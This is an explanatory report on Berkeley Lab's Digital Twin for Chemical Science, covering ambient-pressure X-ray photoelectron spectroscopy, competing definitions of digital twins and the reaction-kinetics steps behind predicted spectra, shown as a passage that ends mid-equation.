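# Berkeley Lab's Digital Twin for Chemical Science

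## What Berkeley Lab announced, and the measurement it concerns

The Digital Twin for Chemical Science (DTCS) is a software platform that helps chemists interpret X-ray measurements of reactions on surfaces while the measurements are still under way. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory managed by the University of California, announced it on 17 February 2026. DTCS works with one technique, ambient-pressure X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy (APXPS). It simulates the signal that a proposed set of chemical reactions would produce, and researchers compare the simulation with the signal they record. Berkeley Lab mainly emphasizes the time saved, saying that analysis that can take weeks or months could take minutes. The name comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a model of a particular physical system that takes in data from that system and informs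 decisions about it.

Jin Qian, a computational chemist in the lab's Chemical Sciences Division, designed the platform and developed it with Ethan Crumlin and Asmita Jana. Crumlin is a staff scientist at the Advanced Light Source (ALS), the lab's synchrotron, an accelerator that supplies very bright X-rays to visiting researchers. The lab's supercomputing facility, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), published its own version of the announcement, *Science on the Double*, whose photo captions place the platform at Beamline 9.3.2, one of the stations where ALS X-rays reach an experiment. Qian wrote the code using NERSC's machines, and NERSC hosts it on its JupyterHub, a service for running programs through a web browser. The Department of Energy's Office of Science, partly through an Early Career Award, and the lab's internal research fund paid for the work. The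 team tested DTCS on silver in contact with water, and the lab reports that the predictions matched earlier experiments and theory.

Qian and Crumlin are co-lead authors of a study and a research briefing on DTCS in *Nature Computational Science*. The Qian Group's publication list gives the study's title as *Digital Twin for Chemical Sciences (DTCS): A Blueprint for Digitizing Chemical Characterization* and shows seven authors and the journal's 2025 volume, so the lab's announcement came some time after the study. This report draws on the lab's statements, the group's talks and earlier papers, and the general literature, but not on the article itself.

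Beamline 9.3.2 will close when the long shutdown for the ALS upgrade begins and will not reopen, according to the ALS's *Beamline 9.3.2* page, though some of its experiments may move to two other beamlines. The ALS expects that shutdown no sooner than October 2027. The whole facility also shut down in July 2026 to replace its main electrical switch station and expects X-rays again in late January 2027, which leaves only part of a year's beam before the upgrade. The lab says that it is still developing the software. It is preparing a DTCS 2.0 for wider use, building twins for infrared and Raman spectroscopy (which probe chemical bonds), and hopes to supply other facilities within a few years. The lab does not say in its public account which ALS instrument will take over from Beamline 9.3.2.

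### From "v.01" to the announcement

The project was at least five years old by then. On 17 March 2021 Qian had a twelve-minute slot at the American Physical Society's March Meeting, which met online that year. In the abstract, Qian and Crumlin (2021), in *Digital Twin*, described a "virtual laboratory infrastructure" that would mimic a research facility, take continuous updates from real experiments and eventually help experimenters to choose what to do next. Qian and Crumlin listed three milestones:

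- quantum-chemistry methods that calculate XPS binding energies more accurately;
- the realisation that a chemical reaction network (CRN), meaning a list of chemical species and the reactions that turn them into one another, with a rate for each reaction, lies at the centre of all the systems they wanted to model, from reactors to solid catalysts;
- a software package, "Digital Twin v.01", in which users describe the chemistry in something close to ordinary chemical notation.

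So there was already code to share in 2021. In an abstract for a 2022 Materials Research Society meeting, Qian and Crumlin listed the package as "v.02" and wrote that the reaction network is "not directly observable". Experimenters can only probe its behaviour over time, through APXPS and other kinds of spectroscopy or through measures of performance such as how many reaction cycles a catalyst completes per second. A spectrum gives some indication of which species are present and in what amounts, but researchers have to infer the reactions that produced them.

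In a December 2022 talk at SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, Qian identified a bottleneck in density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum-mechanical method for computing the energies of molecules and surfaces. Conventional DFT programs can handle only a couple of hundred atoms. *Digital Twin for Corelevel Spectroscopy & real-space KS-DFT* (Qian, 2022) reported a reformulated version suited to systems of more than 10,000 atoms, which predicted binding energies to within about 0.15 electronvolts (eV), the field's unit of energy. The abstract again gives the software's version as v.01, so the version numbers are a poor guide to progress. None of the three abstracts mentions artificial intelligence, but by 2026 the lab was calling the platform "AI-powered".

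### X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy

Everything DTCS does depends on what a photoelectron spectrum contains. Light of high enough energy knocks electrons out of a material. Hertz discovered this photoelectric effect in 1887, Einstein explained it in 1905, and Kai Siegbahn's group turned it into a practical way of analysing materials in the 1950s (Nemšák, 2021, *Another step of the APXPS evolution taken at MAX IV synchrotron*). In X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy (XPS), the light is an X-ray beam of a single known energy, and a detector counts the electrons that come out at each speed.

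Each X-ray photon gives its whole energy to one electron. Some of that energy goes into pulling the electron out of its atom, a little more goes into getting it out of the solid, and the electron carries off the rest as motion. Rearranged, the energy budget gives the quantity of interest:

binding energy = photon energy − kinetic energy − work function

The work function is the energy needed to move an electron from the Fermi level, the top of the filled levels in a metal, into empty space. The formula uses the spectrometer's work function, a constant of the instrument, rather than the sample's. Čechal (2025) explains in *Essential Principles and Practices in X-ray Photoelectron Spectroscopy* that a conducting sample sharing an electrical ground with the instrument also shares its Fermi level, so the sample's own work function cancels out. Insulating samples charge up as electrons leave,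 which adds an unknown voltage to the sum. The simple formula can also fail for molecules bound only weakly to a surface.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2019), a team that included Qian and Crumlin, used 670 eV photons at Beamline 9.3.2 for *Dramatic differences in carbon dioxide adsorption and initial steps of reduction*. If the spectrometer's work function were 4.5 eV (a figure chosen for illustration), an electron arriving with a kinetic energy of 133.1 eV would have had a binding energy of 670 − 133.1 − 4.5 = 532.4 eV. That value identifies it as an oxygen 1s electron, one from the innermost shell of an oxygen atom. Carbon 1s electrons have binding energies around 285 eV and would arrive with a kinetic energy of about 380 eV, so the two elements are easy to tell apart.

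The method also measures mainly the surface of a solid. X-rays go micrometres deep, but an electron that starts more than a few nanometres down will almost certainly lose energy on the way out and end up in the background of the spectrum. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, electrons typically travelled less than 0.9 nanometres, or a few layers of atoms, between such losses.

Oxygen is easy to tell from carbon, but chemists usually also want to know what the oxygen is attached to. For this they use the core-level shift, a small change in an inner electron's binding energy caused by the atom's surroundings. When water meets a clean copper (110) crystal face at room temperature, oxygen 1s peaks appear at 530.8 and 532.4 eV. *Spectromicroscopy of C60 and azafullerene C59N* cites these as typical of water on metals, with the lower peak coming from hydroxyl (an oxygen with one hydrogen) and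 the higher one from intact water. In the example above, an electron from hydroxyl would reach the detector with 134.7 eV instead of 133.1 eV.

Inner electrons take no part in bonding, but bonding still affects their binding energy. Čechal explains this with a simple model that treats the atom's outer electrons as a thin spherical shell with total charge *q* and average radius *r*. The shell produces a uniform electrical potential inside it, proportional to *q*/*r*, which works against the attraction of the nucleus. If the shell gains electron charge or contracts, the inner electrons become easier to remove and their binding energy falls. It rises if a neighbouring atom draws charge away. The lower binding energy for hydroxyl on copper is consistent with its oxygen atom having taken some negative charge from the metal. The model is incomplete because the remaining electrons also rearrange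 around the hole left by the departing electron, which shifts the peak too.

During a reaction, a surface holds the same element in several surroundings at once, and each produces its own peak. The short life of the hole in the inner shell, the instrument and small variations between sites all broaden the peaks, so those only an eV or so apart tend to merge into one lumpy band. Analysts model the band as a sum of bell-like curves and adjust their positions, widths and heights until the sum matches. In *Studying Surface Chemistry of Mixed Conducting Perovskite Oxide Electrodes*, fitting the oxygen 1s band of an oxide electrode under water vapour took four curves, including those at 529.1 eV for oxygen in the crystal lattice, 530.4 eV for oxygen in the surface layers and 531.8 eV for hydroxyl.

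Many different sums of peaks can match a spectrum, so analysts use outside knowledge to narrow the choice. For carbon dioxide on silver, calculations by Ye and colleagues had suggested a species with three oxygen atoms, two bound to the metal and one pointing away. They fitted the oxygen spectrum with two peaks, fixing the gap between them at the calculated 0.7 eV. The peak areas were in a ratio of two to one, as the structure requires. This is decent evidence, but slightly circular because the gap came from theory. A separate measurement of carbon against oxygen gave ratios close to one to three, which makes the case much stronger.

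Their carbon spectra are harder to interpret. When one or two water molecules attach to this species, the calculated carbon 1s energy drops by 0.3 to 0.4 eV, but a third and fourth bring it back to within about 0.1 eV of its original value. The bare species and the one carrying three or four water molecules therefore fall under the same peak, and better curve-fitting will not separate them. Čechal states the general rule that distinct chemical states can share one binding energy.

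Researchers have also long disagreed about the oxygen 1s signals they find between 530.0 and 530.7 eV on oxidised Ag(111), a flat silver crystal face with closely packed atoms. They have attributed the signals to oxygen beneath the surface, disordered oxygen on top of it, or hydroxyl. *NO2 Adsorption on Oxygen-Modified Ag at Ambient Conditions* describes the origin as debated and leans towards hydroxyl, based on calculated energies. Routine analyses can be wrong too. Čechal cites an error rate of up to 60 per cent for published XPS analyses, so faster interpretation is of little use unless it is also more reliable.

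### Getting electrons out through gas

The arithmetic above assumes that the electron reaches the detector with the energy it had on leaving the surface. Gas makes this assumption unreliable, because electrons with energies from a few to some hundreds of eV, including the 133 eV electron in the example, collide readily with gas molecules and lose energy. According to *The new ambient-pressure X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy instrument at MAX-lab*, this is the main reason the great majority of XPS instruments keep the sample below 10⁻⁶ millibar, a billionth of atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, a catalyst has almost no gas to react with.

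APXPS gets around the problem by keeping the gas layer very thin. The sample sits in its gas just in front of a hollow cone with a hole at the tip, generally 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres across according to *Recent Progress with In Situ Characterization of Interfacial Structures*. Electrons pass through the hole along with some of the gas. Pumps remove this gas in several stages, each at a lower pressure than the one before, while electric lenses steer the electrons from stage to stage. With a 0.3 millimetre hole, Axnanda, Crumlin and colleagues (2015), in *Using "Tender" X-ray Ambient Pressure X-Ray Photoelectron Spectroscopy as A Direct Probe*, held water vapour at up to 20 Torr around the sample (atmospheric pressure is 760 Torr) and kept the electron analyser under 4 × 10⁻⁷ Torr, some fifty million times lower. A narrower hole allows a higher pressure around the sample, because less gas leaks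 into the analyser, but it also blocks most of the signal.

Even half a millimetre of gas can remove much of the signal, and the losses grow exponentially with pressure. In argon, Axnanda and colleagues lost 36 per cent of a gold signal at 2.5 Torr and 95 per cent at 15 Torr. With a 0.1 millimetre hole they could still detect gold at 110 Torr, about a seventh of an atmosphere, but the count rate was 0.02 per cent of the rate in vacuum. They attributed much of that loss to equipment shortcomings that upgrades could fix. *Ambient-pressure endstation of the Versatile Soft X-ray (VerSoX) beamline* reports that a gold peak measured at the British synchrotron Diamond kept 0.3 per cent of its height in 30 millibar of nitrogen. That amounted to about 400 counts after eight minutes, which is enough for most purposes.

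"Ambient pressure" experiments usually take place far below atmospheric pressure. Nemšák gives tens of millibar as typical, which is a few per cent of an atmosphere. The two main ways to go higher are to use higher-energy photons, which release faster electrons that get through more gas, and to use a smaller hole, which lets the sample sit closer to it. The Japanese beamline in *BL46XU* can use a 30-micrometre hole. Special instruments reach much higher pressures, and *Extending Ambient Pressure X-ray Photoelectron Spectroscopy to Plasma Studies* (2025) cites one built for catalytic reactions at several bars. Beamline 9.3.2 is at the low end of the range. Its photons have energies between 200 and 900 eV, and Ye and colleagues worked there at no more than 0.45 Torr, less than a thousandth of an atmosphere. Such conditions are closer than a vacuum to those of a working catalyst, but still far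 from those in an industrial reactor.

In return, chemists can see species that are on the surface only because the gas is there, and how they change. *Ambient pressure XPS at MAX IV* (Scardamaglia, Küst and colleagues, 2025) credits groups at the ALS and at BESSY II in Berlin with driving the technique's development, and describes copper warming up in 2 millibar of oxygen. The bare metal turned to one oxide at room temperature and to a second at about 200 °C, while a covering of graphene or boron nitride, each a sheet about one atom thick, delayed oxidation by more than 120 degrees. The technique can also be used with liquids. Axnanda and colleagues dipped a platinum electrode into a salt solution and drew it partly out again, which left a film some 13 nanometres thick. Using higher-energy X-rays to look through the film, they found oxidised platinum forming underneath. Realistic conditions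 also make spectra more crowded. In this experiment, the liquid and the vapour above it added their own oxygen 1s peaks, at about 534 and 537 eV.

The most useful data for a project such as DTCS are spectra taken over time, because they carry information about reaction rates that no single spectrum does. When Ye and colleagues let carbon dioxide onto clean silver, the peak of the adsorbed species was negligible after five minutes and levelled off after an hour. When the gas contained a trace of oxygen, one part to 300 parts carbon dioxide, the peak was strong from the first spectrum. They attributed the delay on clean silver to the need for some carbon dioxide to break up first and supply oxygen atoms for the rest to react with.

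### Why interpretation takes so long

Berkeley Lab says that researchers doing such work usually form a hypothesis, design an experiment, collect data, build theoretical models to interpret the data, and then run further experiments to check the models. Qian attributes the delay to running simulations offline, after the team has gathered as much data as it can, and says the exchange "often takes months before theory and experiment reach consensus". Two days after the announcement, Berkeley Lab (2026) wrote in a round-up of its digital twins that chemistry discoveries take "months or even years to validate". The two statements need not conflict, because validating a discovery takes more work than interpreting a set of spectra. Neither includes a worked example or a breakdown of where the time goes.

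The silver study gives some idea of the work involved. At the beamline, Ye and colleagues cleaned the metal with repeated rounds of argon bombardment and heating, an hour for each step, and then let the surface settle for at least half an hour under each new gas mixture. The theoretical work had more steps. The team considered straight and bent carbon dioxide, on bare silver and next to oxygen atoms; a three-oxygen species, upright and flat; and clusters with one to four water molecules. For each candidate, they ran a DFT calculation on a slab of 64 silver atoms to find the stable arrangement. For the candidates that remained, further calculations gave the free energy at the temperature and pressure of the experiment, and the binding energies to look for in the spectrum. The team needed these results to identify the peaks. They do not say how long the work took.

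Scheduling at the ALS is another likely cause of delay, which the lab's account leaves out. The ALS allocates beam time in half-year cycles, and outside groups apply well ahead. Its latest call for proposals closed on 2 September 2026, almost five months before it next expects to have X-rays, although the present shutdown makes that gap unusual and urgent requests can take a faster route. A group that learns from simulations back home that it should have tried another temperature may have to apply for beam time again.

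Ye and colleagues were left with such a question. In the next reaction step, a water molecule passes a hydrogen atom to the adsorbed species. Their calculations suggested that APXPS might detect this step if they warmed the sample, but all their reported measurements with carbon dioxide were at room temperature. DTCS is meant to produce such suggestions while the sample is still in the beam.

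## What makes a model a digital twin

NASA engineers began using the term "digital twin" around 2010. They wanted a simulation of a vehicle that would take in its sensor readings and "mirror the life of its flying twin". The term has since spread to fields as different as medicine and climate science, and its meaning has loosened. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) traces this history. Several experts told the report's committee that the term has no agreed definition.

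In its DTCS announcement, Berkeley Lab defines digital twins broadly as virtual replicas that use real-time data from a physical system to model its performance and predict its behaviour. A Berkeley Lab explainer compares a static model to a paper map and a digital twin to a map with GPS, which combines the driver's position with past and current traffic to predict the arrival time.

The Academies' committee asks for more. Under its definition, a digital twin:

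- mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system;
- changes as new data arrive from that system;
- can make predictions that go beyond the available data;
- informs decisions that have some value;
- interacts with the system in both directions, so that data from the system change the model and the model's output leads to changes in the system.

The committee took most of this from a 2020 definition by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and added the explicit requirements for prediction and two-way interaction. It also accepted that other definitions may suit other settings.

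Berkeley Lab's broad definition doesn't mention information flowing from the model back to the system, but some of the lab's other statements do. Its February 2026 round-up describes a "continuous feedback loop". Rémi Lehe, who leads work on a twin of an accelerator beamline, says there that a key aspect is "the automated connection between the physical device and the simulation", with updates eventually going both ways, so real-time data alone would not meet his standard.

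### Four things that share the name

A simulation with fixed inputs gives the same answer whatever is happening in the laboratory. A group mostly at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built one for spectroscopy and called it a digital twin. *A digital twin for a chiral sensing platform* (Nyman, Garcia-Santiago and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that tells left-handed molecules from right-handed ones by how they absorb twisted light. Mirrors around the sample strengthen the weak signal but also distort it, sometimes reversing its sign. The group therefore calculated the molecule's optical properties with DFT, fed them into an optical model of the mirrors, and predicted the spectrum of the whole device. They meant the result to guide experiments and help interpret them, but the simulation used no live data.

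Researchers can also fit a model to data once and never update it. Laky (2024), in *Digitalization in Chemical Engineering*, described "digital twins" of the synthesis of lomustine, a cancer drug. One example used six experiments, at three temperatures and two ratios of ingredients, to choose among five possible reaction mechanisms and estimate the rates. Other models of the same process helped to compare ways of manufacturing the drug. Laky's talk opened with the Academies' definition, yet a model fitted to six finished experiments does not change as new data arrive. More data would have helped, because one of the four fitted parameters was estimated at 0.246 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 9.52.

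A model that continuously receives data follows its physical counterpart without anyone having to refit it. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car's digital dashboard, which tracks speed and mileage but does not drive the car.

In the last case, the output also changes what the physical system does. *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories* (Bai, Mosbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that linked chemistry robots in Cambridge and Singapore. Software proposed reaction conditions, a robot in one of the laboratories tested them, and the software used the measured results to make its next proposal. In three days, the system mapped the trade-off between cost and yield for a well-studied reaction. People set the goals, prepared the starting materials and maintained the equipment,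 but did not have to approve each step.

Researchers in manufacturing have names for most of these. In *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, Kritzinger and Karner (2018) sorted published work into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins, and found many models and shadows but few twins. In the usual version of this scheme, a digital model does not exchange data automatically with the physical system, a digital shadow receives data automatically, and a digital twin also sends something back automatically. The Karlsruhe simulation and the lomustine model would both be digital models, and the dashboard is a shadow.

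### How DTCS compares

DTCS simulates a physical system and makes predictions about it. According to Berkeley Lab, it shows how the amount of each chemical species and the resulting spectra will change over time.

It is harder to tell whether DTCS meets the condition on updating. The lab says that the platform's algorithms learn from APXPS data which reactions and rates led to the current observation, and repeatedly uses the phrase "real time". If new spectra keep revising the model during an experiment, DTCS is at least a digital shadow in the loose sense. But in its public account, the lab does not say whether spectra pass from the detector to the software automatically or someone has to load them, or how often the estimated rates change. If a researcher loads a finished set of spectra and the software solves for the rates once, DTCS is closer to the lomustine model, though much faster.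 The silver and water test, as the lab describes it, does not settle the matter, because predictions can match established experiments without a live feed.

In DTCS, a person uses the model's results to adjust the experiment. Qian says that researchers can "change experimental plans based on new findings in real time". The lab calls the platform "a significant step toward autonomous chemical characterization", which implies that DTCS does not yet run the experiment itself.

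The National Academies committee allows information to flow in either direction between a twin and its physical counterpart through automated processes, people or both. The loop can also be slow. Engineers may update an aircraft engine's twin after a flight and use it to plan maintenance, and doctors may update a tumour's twin after a scan and use it to plan treatment. The committee also counts changes to the sensors as a return path. A researcher who reads the output of DTCS and then warms the silver, or switches from measuring oxygen to measuring carbon, has therefore completed the loop. A researcher who only changes their mind about what a peak means has not, because nothing physical has changed.

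Beyond its definition, the committee wants a digital twin to report how confident its predictions are, and it considers a twin untrustworthy without serious work on validation and uncertainty. In its public account, the lab does not say whether DTCS reports uncertainties with its results. Reporting them matters more than the label "digital twin", because a researcher with a few hours of beam time left needs to know whether a suggested mechanism is nearly certain or just the best of several poor fits.

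### The instrument, the sample or the reaction

All these conditions require a physical twin, and the public statements about DTCS differ on what it is. The lab's announcement describes a "digital replica" of APXPS techniques, but a technique is not an object that can send data. In their 2021 abstract, Qian and Crumlin wanted a twin that would "faithfully mimic facilities". The Qian Group says it aims for a digital entity that outputs precise experimental outcomes, such as measurable spectra. According to the lab, the software works out reaction mechanisms and rates from the data.

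A digital twin of the instrument can help deliver a good beam, but it contains no chemistry. For *A General Bayesian Algorithm for the Autonomous Alignment of Beamlines* (2024), researchers simulated the mirrors of an X-ray beamline at NSLS-II, a synchrotron in New York State, and traced how rays travel through the beamline. They used this "digital twin" to compare methods of aligning the beam, because real beam time was too scarce for so many trial runs.

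A twin of the sample would have to follow one particular piece of silver. *A bridge between trust and control*, which concerns automated battery testing, explains why this is difficult. An experiment changes a battery irreversibly, so the digital version has to keep track of the battery's history, whereas a calculation leaves its starting structure unchanged and reusable. Silver surfaces also have histories. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, carbon dioxide adsorbed slowly until some oxygen was present.

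Water should split at the same rate on any two Ag(111) crystals that are equally clean and flat and are at the same temperature and pressure. A list of reactions and rates is therefore closer to a theory of silver and water than to a twin of any particular object in the lab. The model becomes specific to one experiment when the software also estimates what is on the crystal in use now, including oxygen left over from earlier steps.

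DTCS is best read as an attempt to twin a reaction as it happens on one sample, with enough of the instrument included to turn amounts of each species into a spectrum. This reading fits the Academies' scheme, which treats sensors as part of the physical counterpart. It also makes the updating condition more important, because without data from the sample in the beam, the model describes silver in general.

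### Does a person in the loop count?

An automatic connection is easy to check, but it is much harder to establish that a researcher changed the temperature because of a model. A looser rule that counted researchers' own changes would also include much ordinary science. If Ye and colleagues had returned to the beamline months later and warmed the silver because of their calculations, a model's output would have changed an experiment, but few people would call those calculations a digital twin.

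On the other hand, the silver responds to heat the same way whether a person or software turns up the heater. Much useful work with twins also depends on people. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) requires an automatic return path when a twin controls a machine, but accepts that people make the repairs in maintenance. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) counts recommendations among the things a twin can send back. Some facilities may never let software take control. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) says cybersecurity makes control by a twin highly unlikely in large networks of computers and instruments. The paper opts for a digital shadow, though it still calls it a twin.

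For DTCS the lenient reading seems better, as long as the condition on incoming data stays strict. Some surface reactions take minutes or an hour, so a person has time to look at a result and respond. Taking the researcher out would save some of that time but would not change the model's information about the surface. The calculations of Ye and colleagues fail the test because no incoming spectra updated them during the experiment. The case for calling DTCS a twin therefore depends mostly on the live feed, which the lab's public account describes in the least detail.

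### Particle beams at SLAC

SLAC has a clearer example of a digital twin. Its Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS) is an X-ray laser driven by an electron beam, and operators must adjust many magnets and other components to maintain the beam's quality. *SLAC researchers wrangle particle beams with digital doppelgängers* (Tseng, 2025) describes twins of parts of the accelerator that run alongside the real equipment and take in its data. They combine physics models with machine learning because the most detailed physics models are too slow to use in the control room. They also estimate the beam's state between the points where sensors can measure it.

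SLAC has used its models' output to adjust the machine itself. In 2022, operators used pictures from a detailed model of the injector, where the beam begins, to decide which settings to adjust, and the beam improved. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) describes a simulation of the same injector that ran live on SLAC's computers and showed properties of the beam that staff normally cannot measure. After further tuning by an optimisation algorithm, the team reached the best emittance (a measure of how much the beam spreads in size and direction) of commissioning up to then, despite extensive earlier tuning by hand. Some of SLAC's models also feed directly into automatic tuning. Auralee Edelen, a scientist on the project, told Tseng that this reached good settings about three times faster even in small systems.

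Even so, the label does not fit everything SLAC has built. *Expanding LUME to Support Virtual Accelerators and Digital Twins* (Roussel, Miskovich and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a virtual accelerator, which has no connection to live hardware, from a digital twin, which stays synchronised with the real machine and sends information back. Yet it includes under digital twins a "digital shadow" that takes its settings from the live machine at intervals, and central servers that users can read but not write to. These are shadows under the strict reading, but under the lenient one they become twins when an operator tries out a magnet setting on the model and then applies it to the accelerator. Edelen says that a "true digital twin" of the whole LCLS facility would have to include components such as the cooling systems. So far the team has prototypes for many subsystems of the original accelerator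 and is starting to connect them.

SLAC has two advantages over a project like DTCS. Its physical twin is easy to identify because it is a machine with named settings and sensors. The machine also stays in place for years, so its models can build up a history, while a silver crystal at a beamline may get a fresh surface several times a week.

### MATTERIX and the robot chemist

MATTERIX, a simulator for robotic chemistry laboratories, gives almost the opposite result. A team mainly from Toronto and Liverpool (Darvish, Sohal et al., *MATTERIX*, 2026) built it so that chemists can develop an automated procedure on a computer before trying it with real glassware. When a run begins, the software sets the simulated robot to the real robot's position, and a camera locates the objects on the bench. The simulated robot then carries out the task, and after each step the software sends its new position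 to the real robot, which moves to match.

MATTERIX has a very direct return path, so by this measure it is more of a twin than DTCS. It worked reasonably well in trials, where the real robot picked up a beaker and placed it correctly in 9 of 12 attempts and poured water successfully in 9 of 10. In one further case, the simulated beaker fell off the table but the real one didn't, because the simulated table was the wrong size.

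To simulate chemistry in MATTERIX, a user enters a reaction and its approximate rate, and the software calculates how the concentrations change. It can handle only reactions that run in one direction, and it does not use measurements to correct the rates. Darvish and colleagues tested the simulation by having a robot pour hydrogen peroxide into an iodide solution, which turns dark as iodine forms. The simulated reaction ran faster than the real one. They took this as a reason to let the twin learn from experimental data, and they plan to add live feedback from temperature probes, flow meters and cameras. The journal version is appropriately subtitled "toward a digital twin for robotics-assisted chemistry laboratory automation".

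MATTERIX would pass a strict test of data flow because of its robot arm, although its model of the reaction is a simulation with fixed inputs. DTCS has no robot arm, but it is meant to correct its model of the reaction from measurements. For a chemist who wants to know what is happening on a surface, that correction is the more useful part of a digital twin.

### "One of the first"

In its announcement, Berkeley Lab described DTCS as "one of the first digital twins designed specifically for chemical research". It also made the narrower claim that DTCS is among the first to help characterise chemical reactions at interfaces, the boundaries between materials such as silver and water. Berkeley Lab's round-up two days later included only the narrower claim.

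The broad claim is weak if it refers to the platform as published in 2025, because chemists were using the term well before then. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers listed a June 2021 talk, *Accelerated Chemical Reaction Optimization with Active Learning*, on helping chemists build a "reaction digital twin" with fewer experiments. By early 2022, *From Platform to Knowledge Graph* had described a digital twin of a whole chemistry laboratory, including the current status of its equipment. The Karlsruhe work on spectra followed in 2023, and the linked robots in Cambridge and Singapore in January 2024. MATTERIX does not count against the claim, because it appeared in the same journal one volume after DTCS.

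Requiring a digital twin to have an automatic loop between software and laboratory would not support the lab's claim to be first. That definition would exclude the Karlsruhe simulation, but Bai and colleagues' system would still qualify, while DTCS would not because it has a researcher in the loop. The lab has a better argument if it counts from the start of the project, since Qian presented the idea in March 2021, three months before the chemical engineers' talk. But at that point the project was only an early software package and a list of ambitions.

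The narrower claim is much more plausible, because none of these predecessors is designed to work out the reactions on a surface from spectra while an experiment is running. The Karlsruhe twin comes closest because it also predicts a spectrum from quantum calculations, but the molecules it models are in a solution between two mirrors and do not react.

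## From a reaction network to a predicted spectrum

To predict the spectrum of a reacting surface, a program must calculate how much of each chemical species is present at a given moment and where each one appears in the spectrum. Berkeley Lab calls this path from reactions to spectra the "forward loop" of DTCS. The lab's public account gives no equations for it, but chemists usually do such a calculation in five steps. The evidence that DTCS follows them is better for some steps than for others.

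1. List the species and the reactions between them. Qian and Crumlin put the reaction network at the centre of the project in their early abstracts, so this step is certain.
2. Compute free energies and core-electron binding energies with DFT. The Qian Group names electronic structure theory, and thermodynamics and kinetics, as the two "pillar stones" of its digital twin. Ye and colleagues had already computed both kinds of energy for carbon dioxide on silver.
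3. Turn the free energies into rate constants. Berkeley Lab mentions "kinetic parameters" but no formula, so the one below is standard practice.
4. Solve for the amount of each species over time. Qian says that users can see concentrations in the network evolve, which confirms the output but not the equations behind it.
5. Add up one broadened peak per species, weighted by its amount. In a video that accompanies the NERSC announcement, Qian uses DTCS to simulate how spectra change at a silver and water interface. The peak shapes described below are again standard practice.

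### The species and the reactions

Take water vapour over a flat metal surface, where each site has room for one molecule or fragment. A very small network has two lines:

water vapour + empty site ⇌ adsorbed water

adsorbed water + empty site ⇌ hydroxyl + hydrogen

From left to right, the top line describes adsorption, and the bottom line describes dissociation, in which the molecule breaks up and each piece takes a site. From right to left, the lines describe desorption and recombination. This invented network is simpler than one for real silver and water, but it is enough to show how the calculation works.

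Deciding what counts as a species is hard because a water molecule with hydrogen-bonded neighbours may react at a different rate from a lone one and have a different binding energy. If so, it needs its own entry in the list of species and its own reactions. For a single adsorbed species, Ye and colleagues considered clusters with up to four water molecules. Chemists keep their lists manageable by leaving out species they judge unimportant, but the forward calculation does not detect mistaken omissions. If they leave out oxygen beneath the surface, for example, its peak will not appear in the predicted spectrum, whatever rates they choose.

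### Free energies from DFT

An exact quantum description of *n* electrons is a function of 3*n* coordinates, which no computer can handle for a metal surface. DFT instead uses the electron density, a function of only three coordinates. In principle, the density determines the exact energy of the electrons' lowest-energy state, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of that energy, exchange and correlation, which covers quantum effects in how electrons avoid each other. Researchers approximate that part with a formula called a functional, and different functionals give different energies for the same surface.

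The program starts from a guess at the atoms' positions. It solves for the density, computes the force on each nucleus, moves the atoms and repeats until the forces almost vanish. This gives the energy of one stable arrangement. To get a reaction rate, the chemist also needs the transition state, the highest-energy point on the easiest path from reactants to products. Finding it usually means adjusting a chain of in-between arrangements at once, so barriers take much more computing time than stable structures. Calculated barriers also tend to be less accurate, because approximate functionals describe half-broken bonds poorly.

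These energies are for motionless atoms. The free energy, *G*, adds the effect of vibrations and subtracts temperature times entropy, a term that is large for a gas. A molecule landing on a surface loses most of its freedom to move, and with it much of its entropy, so it has a free-energy barrier to cross even if its energy falls steadily as it approaches. At 298 K, each tenfold rise in pressure raises the free energy of the gas by 0.059 eV, which favours adsorption.

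Qian says NERSC's JupyterHub connects "supercomputer-generated theoretical data" with measurements from the facility. This suggests the DFT energies come from separate runs on the supercomputer, although the lab does not say in its public account when they take place.

### Rate constants

The standard formula for a rate constant is the one named after the chemist Henry Eyring:

rate constant = (*kT*/*h*) exp(−Δ*G*‡/*kT*)

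Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *h* Planck's constant and Δ*G*‡ the free-energy barrier. At 298 K, *kT*/*h* is about 6.2 × 10¹² per second. One can think of this as the number of attempts per second, and of the exponential as the fraction that succeed. For a barrier of 0.75 eV, the fraction is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which gives about 1.3 events per second.

The formula assumes that the reactants stay in thermal equilibrium with their surroundings and do not turn back once they cross the top of the barrier. Its simplest form also ignores tunnelling, which can matter when a hydrogen atom moves.

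Applying the formula in both directions gives a link between the two rates:

forward rate constant / backward rate constant = exp(−Δ*G*/*kT*)

where Δ*G* is the free energy of the products minus that of the reactants. Chemists therefore need only one barrier per reaction. The link also protects them from a subtle mistake. If they chose every rate separately, a network with a closed loop of reactions could go on circulating at equilibrium with nothing to drive it, which would make it a perpetual motion machine.

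The Qian Group says on its research page that it approximates realistic systems as networks of fundamental reactions. Its publication list includes two papers from 2018 and 2019 on the mechanism and kinetics of ammonia synthesis on iron. Eyring's formula would fit this approach well, but that is an inference.

### Solving for the amounts

Under the law of mass action, an elementary reaction runs at a speed proportional to the amount of each reactant. On a surface, the natural measure of an amount is the share of sites a species occupies, written θ. With *k*₁ and *k*₋₁ as the rate constants for adsorption and desorption, and *k*₂ and *k*₋₂ for dissociation and recombination, the equations for the small network are:

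dθ(water)/d*t* = *k*₁ θ(empty) − *k*₋₁ θ(water) − *k*₂ θ(water) θ(empty) + *k*₋₂ θ(OH) θ(H)

dθ(OH)/d*t* = *k*₂ θ(water) θ(empty) − *k*₋₂ θ(OH) θ(H)

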